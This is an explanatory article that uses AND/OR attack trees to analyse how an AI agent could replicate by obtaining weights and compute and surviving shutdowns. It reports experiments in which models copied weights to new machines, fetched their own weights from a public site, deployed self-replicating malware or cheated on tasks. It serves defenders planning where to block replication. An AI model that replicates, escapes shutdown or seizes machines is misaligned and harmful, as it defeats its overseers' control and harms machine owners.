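# Attack trees with AND and OR nodes for analysing AI replication

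## What attack trees are and what AI replication requires

An attack tree is a diagram that repeatedly breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals until each is simple enough to judge on its own. Each branching point shows whether the attacker must achieve all of the smaller goals or only one. Security engineers have drawn attack trees for physical safes, email encryption and elections.

A newer concern is that an AI agent could replicate by copying itself onto machines outside its operators' control and keeping the copies running there. An AI agent is a model that can run programs and use online services, rather than only answer questions. It could replicate in more than one way, and an attack tree shows which steps have alternatives and which do not.

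### What a replicating agent needs

A copy of an AI model needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, wherever it runs. It also needs processors with enough memory to hold the weights and run the model. Somebody has to pay for this hardware, unless the agent seizes it. Owners and hosting companies can switch machines off, so the agent also needs a way to keep running if they do, such as copies elsewhere.

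Published definitions cover different parts of AI replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica without human supervision. The agent must copy its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in to other machines. The definition does not require the replica to keep running for any particular length of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes persistence, the ability to continue operating despite attempts at shutdown, among the capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control.

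Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down two conditions for an agent that supports itself without a human sponsor. Its expected revenue $R$ over some period must cover its operating costs, which include running the model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and absorbing failed attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

And new working copies must start up faster than other people take existing ones down:

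$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Meeting one condition does not help with the other. An agent with plenty of money but only one server stops running when the hosting company closes its account. The condition on copies also compares two rates, so it only makes sense over a period of time. That is a good reason to include a duration in the goal at the top of a replication tree, such as "a population of AI copies keeps itself running for a stated period". A replica that starts on a second server and stops running an hour later would meet the narrower definition above but not this goal.

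*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes autonomous replication as a combination of making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to changing circumstances or security measures. This is a reasonable description but a misleading guide to defence, because some of these items are necessary for any replication and others only for some kinds. An agent that rents servers needs money. But *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers small models that would spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes, and a copy on a hijacked TV box pays no rent. Such a program could also either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site, so closing the site would not stop a copy that brought its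 own. Computing power, however, is always necessary, because weights can't run without a processor.

The list doesn't show how its four items combine, and it is wrong to read them either as joint requirements or as alternatives. A reader who treats them as joint requirements will conclude that an agent unable to earn money is harmless, and that a defender need only deny any one item. One who treats them as alternatives will be alarmed by any model that can earn money and will think a defender has to deny all four.

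Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a handbook for software designers, illustrates the same problem with an outline headed "Attack voting equipment". The outline has two entries, gathering knowledge (from an insider or from the components) and gaining insider access (at the vendor or by illegal entry). Without the words "and" and "or", a reader could take the outline to mean one attack with four steps, or four attacks with one step each. It is meant to show that the attacker needs knowledge from either source and access by either means, which makes four attacks with two steps each. Shostack points out that writing "and" after a line doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reader can't tell which other line the word refers to.

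### Schneier's safe

The standard example comes from *Attack Trees* (1999), a magazine article for programmers by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. The root goal, at the top of the tree, is to open a safe. Beneath it are four subgoals, or children: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The root is an OR node, which means the attacker reaches it by achieving at least one of its children.

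An attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. Eavesdropping is one of several ways to get it from the owner. The attacker must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Eavesdropping is therefore an AND node, a subgoal that the attacker reaches only by achieving all of its children. A step that the tree does not break down further, such as cutting the safe open, is a leaf.

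Schneier then marks every leaf as possible or impossible and passes the marks upward. An OR node is possible if any child is possible. An AND node is possible only if every child is. With Schneier's marks, which are purely illustrative, two ways in remain: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. In outline, with the type of each node written out:

- Open the safe (OR): possible
  - Pick the lock: impossible
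  - Learn the combination (OR): possible
    - Find it written down: impossible
    - Get it from the owner (OR): possible
      - Bribe the owner: possible
      - Threaten or blackmail the owner: impossible
      - Eavesdrop (AND): impossible
        - Listen in on a conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open: possible
  - Install the safe improperly: impossible

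Eavesdropping works only if both of its parts work, so even an excellent microphone is useless if the owner never says the number aloud. Bribery does work, and this result carries up the tree because one working child is enough for "get it from the owner", "learn the combination" and the root. If the owner were incorruptible, "learn the combination" would become impossible, but the root would still be possible because the saw still works. To protect this safe, a defender has to block both bribery and cutting, and has no reason to spend money on a better lock.

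Besides possible or impossible, an analyst can mark leaves as legal or illegal, or as needing special equipment or not, and pass those labels upward in a similar way. Shostack recommends that beginners use trees with only OR nodes, which are easier to draw and read. Trees for replication need AND nodes too, because a copy must have weights and a processor at the same time.

### Attacks as sets of steps

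The marks settle whether the goal is within reach. To find out which combinations of steps reach it, an analyst treats an attack as a set of leaves and asks, for each set, whether it gets to the root. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) works through a small case, a thief who wants a victim's PIN. The thief can steal the notebook that contains it (call this leaf $n$) or can mount a cyberattack, which requires both intercepting transactions ($t$) and exploiting a weak form of the RSA encryption method ($p$). The function that decides whether an attack reaches a node goes by the name of structure function. Write $f_v(A) = 1$ if the set of leaves $A$ reaches node $v$, and 0 if it does not. A leaf has the value 1 when it belongs to $A$. For the other nodes,

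$$f_{\text{AND}}(A) = \prod_i f_i(A), \qquad f_{\text{OR}}(A) = \max_i f_i(A)$$

where $i$ runs over the children of the node. The set $\{t\}$ gives $1 \times 0 = 0$ for the cyberattack and 0 for the notebook, so interception alone gets the thief nothing. Both $\{n\}$ and $\{t, p\}$ succeed. So does $\{n, t, p\}$, but wastefully, since a thief who already has the notebook can skip the rest. A minimal attack is a set of leaves that achieves the root goal and fails if any one of them is missing. Here there are two, $\{n\}$ and $\{t, p\}$.

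*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it permits. Two trees with different branching are equivalent if they permit the same attacks, though the branching still matters to the people who draw and read them. To derive this set, an analyst replaces each AND node that has an OR node among its children with a choice between versions of that AND node, one for each alternative, and repeats this until only a single choice among complete attacks remains.

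One of their examples, breaking into a building, is small enough to supply most of the remaining vocabulary. There are three attacks:

- steal the key and open the door
- force the lock and open the door
- pick the lock and open the door

Opening the door is a bottleneck, a leaf that belongs to every minimal attack, so nothing else in the tree can replace it. Stealing the key, forcing the lock and picking the lock are substitutes under an OR node. A defender who bricks up the door stops every attack with one measure, while one who leaves the door alone must prevent the theft, the forcing and the picking. Opening the door is therefore a blocking set by itself, and the three substitutes together form another. A blocking set is a set of leaves whose denial stops every minimal attack and from which the defender cannot drop any member. Blocking sets can differ in size, and the one with the fewest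 leaves need not be the cheapest or the most practical. The PIN tree has no bottleneck. Its blocking sets are $\{n, t\}$ and $\{n, p\}$, and both include the notebook.

A step that is a bottleneck in an attack tree may not be one in reality, because the analyst may have left out alternatives. For example, if a tree for breaking into a building omits the windows, "open the door" looks irreplaceable even though an intruder could climb through a window.

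Treating an attack as a set also loses information. Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately leave out order in time, so their version doesn't record that the attacker must get the key before opening the door. Leaves can also be shared between branches. For example, a single stolen password might open both a cloud account and the wallet that pays for it. Diagrams with shared leaves are still called attack trees, although they are not strictly trees because some nodes have more than one parent. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than 30 such methods, note that most calculations on a true tree take time proportional to the number of nodes. With shared leaves, the worst case can grow exponentially.

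### Accidents and choices

The AND and OR diagram is older than computer security. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to show how component failures lead to the failure of a whole system, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). Their first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that the study showed analysts could break a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller observable events, give each a probability, and combine these into an estimate for the whole. They see the study as an inspiration for work on AI, but warn that the classical method assumes analysts can specify the ways of failing in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings.

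Weiss applied the idea to security in 1991 with "threat logic trees", the first of which showed how an intruder could obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack trees" to Salter and co-authors in 1998, a year before the Schneier article that usually gets the credit.

Attack trees use the same AND and OR gates as fault trees. A minimal attack is what fault-tree analysts call a minimal cut set, and a blocking set is what they call a minimal path set. The leaves, however, are different. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods that combine the two diagrams, calls the leaves of a fault tree basic events, which are failures of single parts, and those of an attack tree basic attack steps. Parts fail by chance but attackers choose their steps, which changes what both kinds of gate mean for a defender.

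Removing a branch from an OR node in a fault tree removes that branch's share of the risk, but in an attack tree the attacker can switch to another branch. For example, a cooling system might fail if either a valve sticks or a cable corrodes, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. Fitting a cable that cannot corrode cuts the yearly risk by about half, because the valve does not stick more often as a result. But when a burglar can enter a house through either of two unlocked doors, the burglar will use the other if one is bolted. Removing a branch from an attack tree's OR node therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker's next choice is worse than the one removed, and the defender gains little if it is nearly as good.

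AND nodes change too, and treating them as in a fault tree can be even more misleading. Engineers install two pumps so that cooling is lost only if both break. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking and the breakdowns are unrelated, the chance that both break is 1 in a million. But a saboteur who can disable one pump may well be able to disable the other on the same night, so a figure that assumes unrelated breakdowns no longer applies.

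A single leaf can involve chance, choice or both. In Schneier's tree, someone installs the safe badly on purpose, but a careless locksmith could cause the same defect, and a fault tree for the safe would list it too. When an AI agent looks for machines to run on, it decides whether to try a given device, but whether that device has an exploitable flaw is largely luck.

Because the leaves are choices, an analyst also has to know who the attacker is. Schneier gives human examples. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students testing a system's security will seldom resort to bribery or blackmail, so the same tree gives different answers for each. The timing of the choices also matters. Describing an attack as a set of steps works fairly well for an attacker who settles on all the steps beforehand, but less well for an adaptive attacker,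 who picks each step after seeing how earlier ones turned out. Qu and colleagues expect a mature self-supporting agent to be adaptive in this sense, testing changes to its own tools and tactics and undoing those that fail.

Several similar diagrams are easy to confuse with attack trees. A linear attack chain, or kill chain, shows one route as a series of stages, with no alternatives. An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Jackson and colleagues explain that it starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and follows the success or failure of each safety system forward to the possible outcomes. An attack graph follows sequences of events through a system, so it shows the order of steps, which a basic attack tree leaves out.

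### Whether an agent would try

All of this takes for granted that somebody is attacking. A root marked "possible" means that an attacker who set out to reach it could do so. It carries no information about whether anybody will set out. People who study AI risk call what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity, and the distinction amounts to splitting a probability in two:

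$$P(\text{replication}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The tree deals with the right-hand factor. Researchers also measure that factor when they instruct a model to copy itself and watch how far it gets, because they prompt the attempt themselves.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an experimental paper, distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-replicating agents and agents that replicate on their own initiative. Deliberate release depends mainly on human propensity, and one willing person may be enough. Qu and colleagues suggest that a developer might launch such an agent for profit, or simply as an open-ended experiment. For agents acting on their own initiative, the experimental paper puts the required capabilities within reach but adds that current systems may not yet have a persistent motivation to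 replicate.

An AI may not need a persistent motivation to replicate. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses work by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests that a motive could come from ordinary training, which rewards models for pursuing assigned problems aggressively by whatever means they find. METR's testers saw agents routinely try to cheat on the hardest tasks. Such an agent might take extra computing power because a task was going badly, even if it had no wish to survive. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment that is consistent with this. Researchers gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting objectives for moving a shared piece of software to a new programming language, and the instances deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Deploying malware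 that copies itself is different from a model copying its own weights, so the experiment is evidence about willingness to use drastic means but hardly any evidence about AI replication.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. The study shows that an attempt can happen in a staged setting, but not how often one would happen elsewhere, which probably varies with the task and the pressure on the agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* deliberately varied the pressure by adding an automated process that periodically shut down some of the services the agent had deployed.

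The two factors are not perfectly separable. An agent might be willing to rent a server with money it has earned but unwilling to break into anyone's computer, even if it could. The analyst should then mark the break-in leaves impossible, much as Schneier sets bribery aside for the graduate students, which lowers the chance of success given an attempt. Propensity therefore affects both whether the agent tries at all and which leaves it is willing to carry out.

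## An AND-OR tree for AI replication and the substitutes it reveals

Risk analysts have already applied an AND-OR diagram to an AI danger larger than replication. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe. In their scenario people build a "seed AI", which repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power destructively. Six conditions must all hold:

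- an AI can in fact reach superintelligence this way
- people create a seed AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

Barrett and Baum join these conditions with AND, which implies that removing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. They state this strong claim openly. Either reliable containment or safe goals would therefore be enough, even if the other failed completely. An AI might still do enormous damage without ever improving itself, but the tree's top event doesn't cover that case.

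Barrett and Baum assign no numbers to their tree because many of the quantities are highly uncertain, and they leave quantifying it to future work. They also leave the type of two gates open, labelling them "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the failure of safety measures that designers build in before launch with the failure of measures that people take while the AI is improving itself. If either kind of measure can keep the AI's goals safe by itself, both must fail before the goals become unsafe, so the gate is AND. The gate is OR if the goals stay safe only when both kinds work, since a single failure is then enough to make them unsafe.

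An explanation can also change a gate partway through. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if people cannot contain the finished superintelligence. They then restate this as the AI taking off and nobody containing it. This changes the gate from OR to AND, so people would need only one of the two barriers to hold instead of both.

Several OR nodes in the tree have a catch-all child such as "other seed AI". This is honest, but it limits what a defender can learn, because every blocking set for such a node has to include "other", and nobody knows how to block an unidentified step.

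### A small tree for replication

The tree below, an original illustration rather than a published model, applies the method to replication. It omits catch-alls and many real routes so that readers can check every result by hand. Each leaf has a letter.

- A population of AI copies keeps itself running for a stated period (AND)
  - Obtain weights (OR)
    - **O**: the agent copies its own weights
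    - **P**: the agent uses publicly released weights
  - Obtain compute, meaning machines that can run the model (OR)
    - Rent machines and pay for them (AND)
      - **R**: rent machines
      - Obtain money (OR)
        - **E**: earn it
        - **S**: steal it
    - **M**: take over machines that belong to somebody else
  - **K**: the population survives shutdowns

The root is an AND node because every copy needs both weights and a machine, and a copy that cannot survive shutdowns disappears when somebody notices it. Money is deep in the tree, under renting, because no other branch requires it.

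*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes METR's 2023 list of steps, in which the agent first makes money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", and then uses "money or other resources" to obtain computing power. These steps contain two of the tree's OR nodes, one between freelance work and cybercrime and another between money and other resources.

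### Six minimal attacks

An analyst can derive every minimal attack without relying on imagination. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give rules for building the list from the bottom of the tree upwards. Write $[v]$ for the minimal attacks on node $v$. Then for a leaf $a$ and any nodes $u$ and $v$ of a true tree,

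$$[a] = \{\{a\}\}$$
$$[\text{OR}(u,v)] = [u] \cup [v]$$
$$[\text{AND}(u,v)] = \{A \cup B : A \in [u],\ B \in [v]\}$$

An OR node pools the attacks on its children, and an AND node combines every attack on one child with every attack on the other. Applied to the replication tree, the rules give:

$$[\text{money}] = \{\{E\},\{S\}\}$$
$$[\text{rent and pay}] = \{\{R,E\},\{R,S\}\}$$
$$[\text{compute}] = \{\{R,E\},\{R,S\},\{M\}\}$$
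$$[\text{weights}] = \{\{O\},\{P\}\}$$

The root combines two ways to obtain weights with three ways to obtain compute, and adds $K$ to each combination.

| | Rent with earned money | Rent with stolen money | Take over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights | $\{O,R,E,K\}$ | $\{O,R,S,K\}$ | $\{O,M,K\}$ |
| Public weights | $\{P,R,E,K\}$ | $\{P,R,S,K\}$ | $\{P,M,K\}$ |

The seven leaves can form 128 sets, of which 33 reach the root. Six of the 33 are minimal, and the other 27 each consist of a minimal attack plus unnecessary steps, such as when an agent takes over machines and also earns money it doesn't need. An analyst can ignore those 27, because in a tree of plain AND and OR nodes, adding a step never makes a successful attack fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call this property coherence.

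Mauw and Oostdijk's older method produces the same six attacks here but can give different results for other trees. It lets a step occur more than once in an attack and keeps attacks that contain unnecessary steps. If a thief can either break a window, or break a window and pick a lock, their method counts two attacks, while Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues count only breaking the window. Counting only minimal attacks is better for finding substitutes, because adding unnecessary steps to an attack does not create a real alternative to it.

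### Four ways to block them

In the same tree, a defender can stop an AND node by stopping any one of its children, but must stop every child to stop an OR node. Stopping "obtain weights" therefore requires denying both $O$ and $P$. Stopping "obtain compute" requires denying $M$ and preventing paid rental, either by denying $R$ or by denying both sources of money. The root is an AND node, so stopping any one of its three children is enough, which gives four blocking sets.

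| Blocking set | What the defender must prevent | Minimal attacks left if the defender misses one leaf |
|---|---|---|
| $\{K\}$ | The population surviving shutdowns | 6 |
| $\{O,P\}$ | Use of the agent's own weights and of public ones | 3, whichever leaf is missed |
| $\{R,M\}$ | Renting machines and taking them over | 4 if $R$ is missed, 2 if $M$ is missed |
| $\{M,E,S\}$ | Taking over machines, earning money and stealing it | 2, whichever leaf is missed |

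The counts in the last column show that half-finished defences differ in how many attacks they leave open. A defender who aims at $\{M,E,S\}$ but fails to stop theft leaves an agent two attacks, both of which depend on stolen money. The counts do not measure danger, since one easy attack is worse than four hopeless ones.

$\{M,E,S\}$ belongs on the list even though it is larger than $\{R,M\}$. Renting a server is ordinary business, so a defender may be unable to forbid it but able to make it hard for an agent to pay. Which set is cheaper depends on costs that the bare tree does not include.

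In fault-tree analysis, which is used to study safety, blocking sets are called minimal path sets. *BFL* (2022), which develops a logic for querying fault trees, describes them as minimal sets of events that keep the system working as long as those events stay operational. In one of its examples, a system has two minimal cut sets of two events each, with no event in common. It has four minimal path sets, one for each way of picking one event from each cut set. The replication tree has six minimal attacks, which are the equivalent of minimal cut sets, but it also has only four blocking sets because its attacks overlap so much.

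Each blocking set has to contain at least one leaf from each of the six attacks, and mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, use minimal hitting sets to work out which assumptions a cryptographic protocol needs, such as a key staying secret. One of their examples shows why the attacks must be minimal before anyone looks for ways to stop them. Bob checks that Alice is present by sending her a fresh number to sign. There are three attacks:

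- An impostor with Alice's key forges the signature. Only the secrecy of Alice's key prevents this.
- An impostor replays an old signature on a repeated number. Only the freshness of the number prevents this.
- An impostor forges Alice's signature and, in a second conversation, Bob's. The secrecy of either key would prevent this.

The defender must protect Alice's key to stop the simple forgery. That also stops the double forgery, so Bob's key doesn't matter. An analyst who kept superfluous attacks on the list might see that protecting either key stops the double forgery, and wrongly conclude that the defender can choose between them.

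Mittal and Thakkar prove that there is exactly one minimal solution when every minimal attack can be stopped in only one way, and more than one otherwise. Every minimal attack in the replication tree has three or four leaves, so defenders can choose where to intervene. The list of minimal attacks and the list of blocking sets determine each other, so an analyst can check one against the other. Each attack rebuilt from the four blocking sets contains $K$, either $O$ or $P$, and either $M$, which belongs to both remaining sets, or $R$ with one of $E$ and $S$. These combinations again give six attacks.

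### Testing for bottlenecks and substitutes

$K$ is the only leaf that appears in all six attacks, so it is the only bottleneck. An analyst can check whether any leaf is a bottleneck by asking whether some attack succeeds without it. In *ATM*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023) built a formal language for such questions and tried it on a tree for attacking a small satellite. To get administrator access to the ground station's database, the attacker must obtain credentials by phishing, log in with them, and then exploit either a misconfiguration or a software vulnerability. The phishing and the login are therefore bottlenecks, while the misconfiguration and the vulnerability are substitutes for each other.

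In the replication tree, a substitute can replace one node or a pair. $O$ and $P$ can replace each other, while $M$ replaces either $R$ and $E$ together or $R$ and $S$ together. Earned and stolen money can replace each other only for an agent that rents, and neither can replace $R$.

Replication requires both weights and compute, but it doesn't require any single leaf under either. To withhold compute in this tree, a defender has to block at least two routes to it, renting and takeovers. The statement "No AI can replicate without computing power" is true, but it can hide this by making computing power look like a single thing to withhold.

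$K$ looks different from weights and compute only because the tree does not break it down. Suppose a population can survive shutdowns either by hiding ($K_1$) or by starting new copies faster than people remove old ones ($K_2$). If an OR node over these two leaves replaces $K$, the tree has twelve minimal attacks and no bottleneck leaf, and the blocking set $\{K\}$ becomes $\{K_1,K_2\}$. Conversely, if an analyst draws "obtain weights" as a single leaf $W$, it becomes a bottleneck, although nothing about the weights has changed. Anyone who claims that a step is a bottleneck should therefore explain how finely they have divided it.

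Bottlenecks also depend on the agent. If an agent will neither steal money ($S$) nor break into machines ($M$), only $\{O,R,E,K\}$ and $\{P,R,E,K\}$ remain, so $R$, $E$ and $K$ are all bottlenecks. Stopping this agent from earning money is a complete defence, but it gives no protection against an agent willing to use $M$.

A step that an agent happened to lack is not necessarily a bottleneck. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) calls an event critical in a given situation if adding it would turn non-failure into failure. Suppose an agent has managed $O$, $R$ and $K$ but has no money. Earning some would now complete the attack, so $E$ is critical, as are $S$ and $M$. An investigator could truthfully report that the agent failed for lack of money, but a reader could wrongly infer that agents need money.

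### Different drawings of the same attacks

*An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018) lists the laws for redrawing a tree without changing its meaning. The most useful one here allows an AND node to distribute over an OR node:

$$\text{AND}(A, \text{OR}(B,C)) \approx \text{OR}(\text{AND}(A,B), \text{AND}(A,C))$$

For example, needing a machine and either of two sets of weights is the same as needing either a machine with the first set or a machine with the second. Mauw and Oostdijk use this law, together with a rule that merges an AND node into the AND node above it, to expand a tree into complete attacks. They prove that the expansion always ends and produces the same final form for trees with the same attacks. Two analysts can therefore check whether their trees describe the same attacks by expanding both.

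Fully expanded, the replication tree is a single OR node over six AND nodes, one for each minimal attack. This form is clumsy, with 22 leaf entries instead of seven, but it makes substitutes easy to see because each attack appears whole. The attacks $\{O,M,K\}$ and $\{P,M,K\}$ differ only in the source of the weights. Replacing $R$ and $E$ in $\{O,R,E,K\}$ with $M$ gives $\{O,M,K\}$. In the compact tree, a reader comparing $R$ with $M$ could miss that renting also brings in the money branch.

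A compact tree can also be rearranged the other way, into an AND node over several OR nodes:

$$K \wedge (O \vee P) \wedge (R \vee M) \wedge (M \vee E \vee S)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each part of the formula is one of the four blocking sets, and the attacker must get past every part. Because $M$ now appears twice, this form is equivalent only if repeating a leaf makes no difference. That would hold for Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, who treat attacks as sets, but not for Mauw and Oostdijk, whose definition would count an attack in which an agent takes over machines twice as a different attack.

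Expanding a large tree by hand is impractical. Ten two-way choices under one AND node have only 20 leaves but 1,024 minimal attacks.

The shape of a tree also matters when defenders act on a subgoal instead of a leaf. Caltais and colleagues show that equivalent fault trees can behave differently when somebody intervenes on a node in the middle. Their running example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where the public watches an underwater camera and alerts a lock operator when fish want to pass. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Forcing the middle node "the alert fails" to be true keeps the lock shut even if the power is on and everybody is paying attention.

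"Obtain weights" is a similar node in the replication tree. Weights are large files, so a host that blocked very large transfers onto new machines might stop an agent from copying either its own weights or public ones. The expanded tree has no "obtain weights" node, so this one measure would have to be listed separately against $O$ and $P$. A defender may therefore need fewer measures than there are leaves in a blocking set.

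### Whether another model's weights count

Leaf $P$ lets an agent start a population from any publicly released model, which may not be the model the agent runs on. Whether this counts as self-replication depends partly on the definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires a replica of the agent itself, with its own weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* likewise requires the system to copy itself to the target machine and run there. It notes that METR's framework is looser in not requiring an agent to be able to extract its weights or escape its developer's control.

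In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working replica in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The replica was a copy of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model whose files the researchers had placed on the starting machine. This result is good evidence that Claude could install a model on another machine, but it is not evidence about $O$ for Claude, because Claude had no access to its own weights.

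With a strict root, "a population of copies of this same model", the tree leads to very different defences for closed and open models. For a closed model, the analyst must delete $P$, which makes $O$ a bottleneck alongside $K$, so keeping the weights secure is a complete defence by itself. For an open-weight model, $P$ supplies the agent's own weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, notes in its report on protecting model weights that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. A defender then cannot use the blocking set $\{O,P\}$ and has to choose among the other three blocking sets.

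Defenders have good reason to prefer a broader root that counts copies of whatever model the population runs. If Claude starts a Qwen model that goes on to copy itself, Claude is involved only in the first step. After that, the population consists of Qwen copies, whose own weights are the same files as the public ones. That population would be just as hard to remove as one started by a Qwen model. The tree therefore keeps $P$.

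In the experiments, some agents also did something close to replacing $O$ with $P$ during a run. Most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were on. In a smaller share of runs, and without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there.

Even a broadly defined root leaves borderline cases. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes distillation, or training a new model to imitate an existing one. The analyst would have to add a separate leaf for the distilled model or exclude it in the root's definition, because it would be neither the agent's own weights nor a public release.

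### How long a copy must run

The rules for deriving minimal attacks don't depend on what the root means. In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (2019), Mantel and Probst criticise the standard definitions for this, because they specify which steps make up an attack but not whether carrying them out achieves the goal at the root. Mantel and Probst argue that analysts should choose a criterion for success, including whether the result must last. A bank robber succeeds on obtaining the money, even if it is all gone a year later, but a spy who wants continuing access to a system succeeds only if they still have the key after it changes.

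A single copy that runs for an hour succeeds by the robber's standard. $K$ then drops out of the tree, which removes the only bottleneck, and the blocking sets are $\{O,P\}$, $\{R,M\}$ and $\{M,E,S\}$. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* uses a similar criterion and counts a run as successful once the replica answers requests. The researchers judge separately whether a replica can make another. In their longest demonstration, one model copied itself across three more machines in under three hours, and then they stopped it. A defender learns little about $K$ from this, because the experiment ended before anybody tried to remove the copies.

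The opposite extreme, requiring the population to run forever, is too strict because nobody could ever confirm it. The replication tree uses a third option that Mantel and Probst mention, which is that the goal must hold for some duration. The duration applies to the population, not to any one copy. A population could last a month even if no copy ran for more than a day, as long as each copy started a successor before it stopped.

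The requirements for $K$ depend on the period chosen. Surviving for a day may only require that nobody looks, but surviving for a year probably requires outlasting a determined search. Two analysts who choose different periods can therefore draw identical trees and still disagree about whether $K$ is possible.

Mantel and Probst also ask how certain an analyst should be that the attack brought about the goal. This question matters for popular open-weight models. People run copies of them on many machines because they find them useful, so "a population of copies is running" is true without any attack. The root needs the words "keeps itself" to exclude copies that people maintain on purpose. Some cases remain unclear even with those words, such as a copy that a person starts deliberately and then forgets about while it keeps paying for its own server.

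### How finely to divide a step

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. It groups them into nine categories and does not regard the list as exhaustive. Replacing leaf $O$ with all 38, as alternatives under an OR node, would add detail to the replication tree, but it would also raise the number of minimal attacks from six to 117 and expand the blocking set $\{O,P\}$ to 39 leaves.

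That tree would be wrong as well as large, because an OR node means that each method under it is enough by itself. RAND counts a method as successful if it directly helps an attacker get closer to the weights, even when the attacker needs other methods to finish. Some of the methods belong together under AND nodes, and others, most obviously military takeover, hardly apply to an AI agent without human help.

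Leaving $O$ whole can also mislead, because a single leaf makes it look as if one measure could deny $O$, whereas RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others. A sensible rule is to divide a leaf when its parts need different defences, and to stop when further division would not change what anyone does. Without such a limit, detail accumulates quickly. Barrett and Baum's tree covers three approaches to giving an AI safe goals, five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which each failure could happen, which makes 30 bottom nodes for this one condition.

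There is another reason to divide a leaf, which is that it may turn out to overlap with a leaf elsewhere. Suppose that on closer inspection $O$ and $M$ both come down to one break-in, $B$, at a data centre that holds the agent's weights and has machines to run them. The combining rules then produce six sets, as before:

- $\{B,K\}$
- $\{B,R,E,K\}$
- $\{B,R,S,K\}$
- $\{P,B,K\}$
- $\{P,R,E,K\}$
- $\{P,R,S,K\}$

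The second, third and fourth sets all contain $\{B,K\}$ plus unnecessary steps, so only three minimal attacks remain. One of them needs two leaves, fewer than any attack in the original tree. This attack would not have appeared if $O$ and $M$ had been kept separate.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a test for when an analyst can safely replace part of a tree with a single leaf. The node at the top of that part must be a module, meaning that everything below it connects to the rest of the tree only through that node. "Obtain weights" is a module in the original tree. It stops being one once the break-in $B$ serves both weights and compute, and analysing the two branches separately would then count $B$ twice.

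### When the order of steps matters

The six attacks are unordered sets of steps. Mantel and Probst let the steps under a plain AND node happen in any order, which would turn the six sets into 108 sequences. Many of these are absurd, such as surviving shutdowns before obtaining any weights or machines. Analysts can exclude them with a sequential AND (SAND), whose children must succeed from left to right. Mantel and Probst use one for a thief who copies bank cards, because the thief must install a card reader before reading data from it. A plain AND is enough for a thief who takes a customer's card and PIN, because the thief can get them in either order.

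Adding order to the tree leaves the bottleneck and the blocking sets unchanged as long as each of the six attacks has at least one feasible order, because a denied leaf is unavailable in any order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) gives the sequential AND (SAND) a formal meaning and proves that adding it creates no new equivalences between ordinary trees. SAND also distributes over OR, so an analyst can expand an ordered tree in the usual way.

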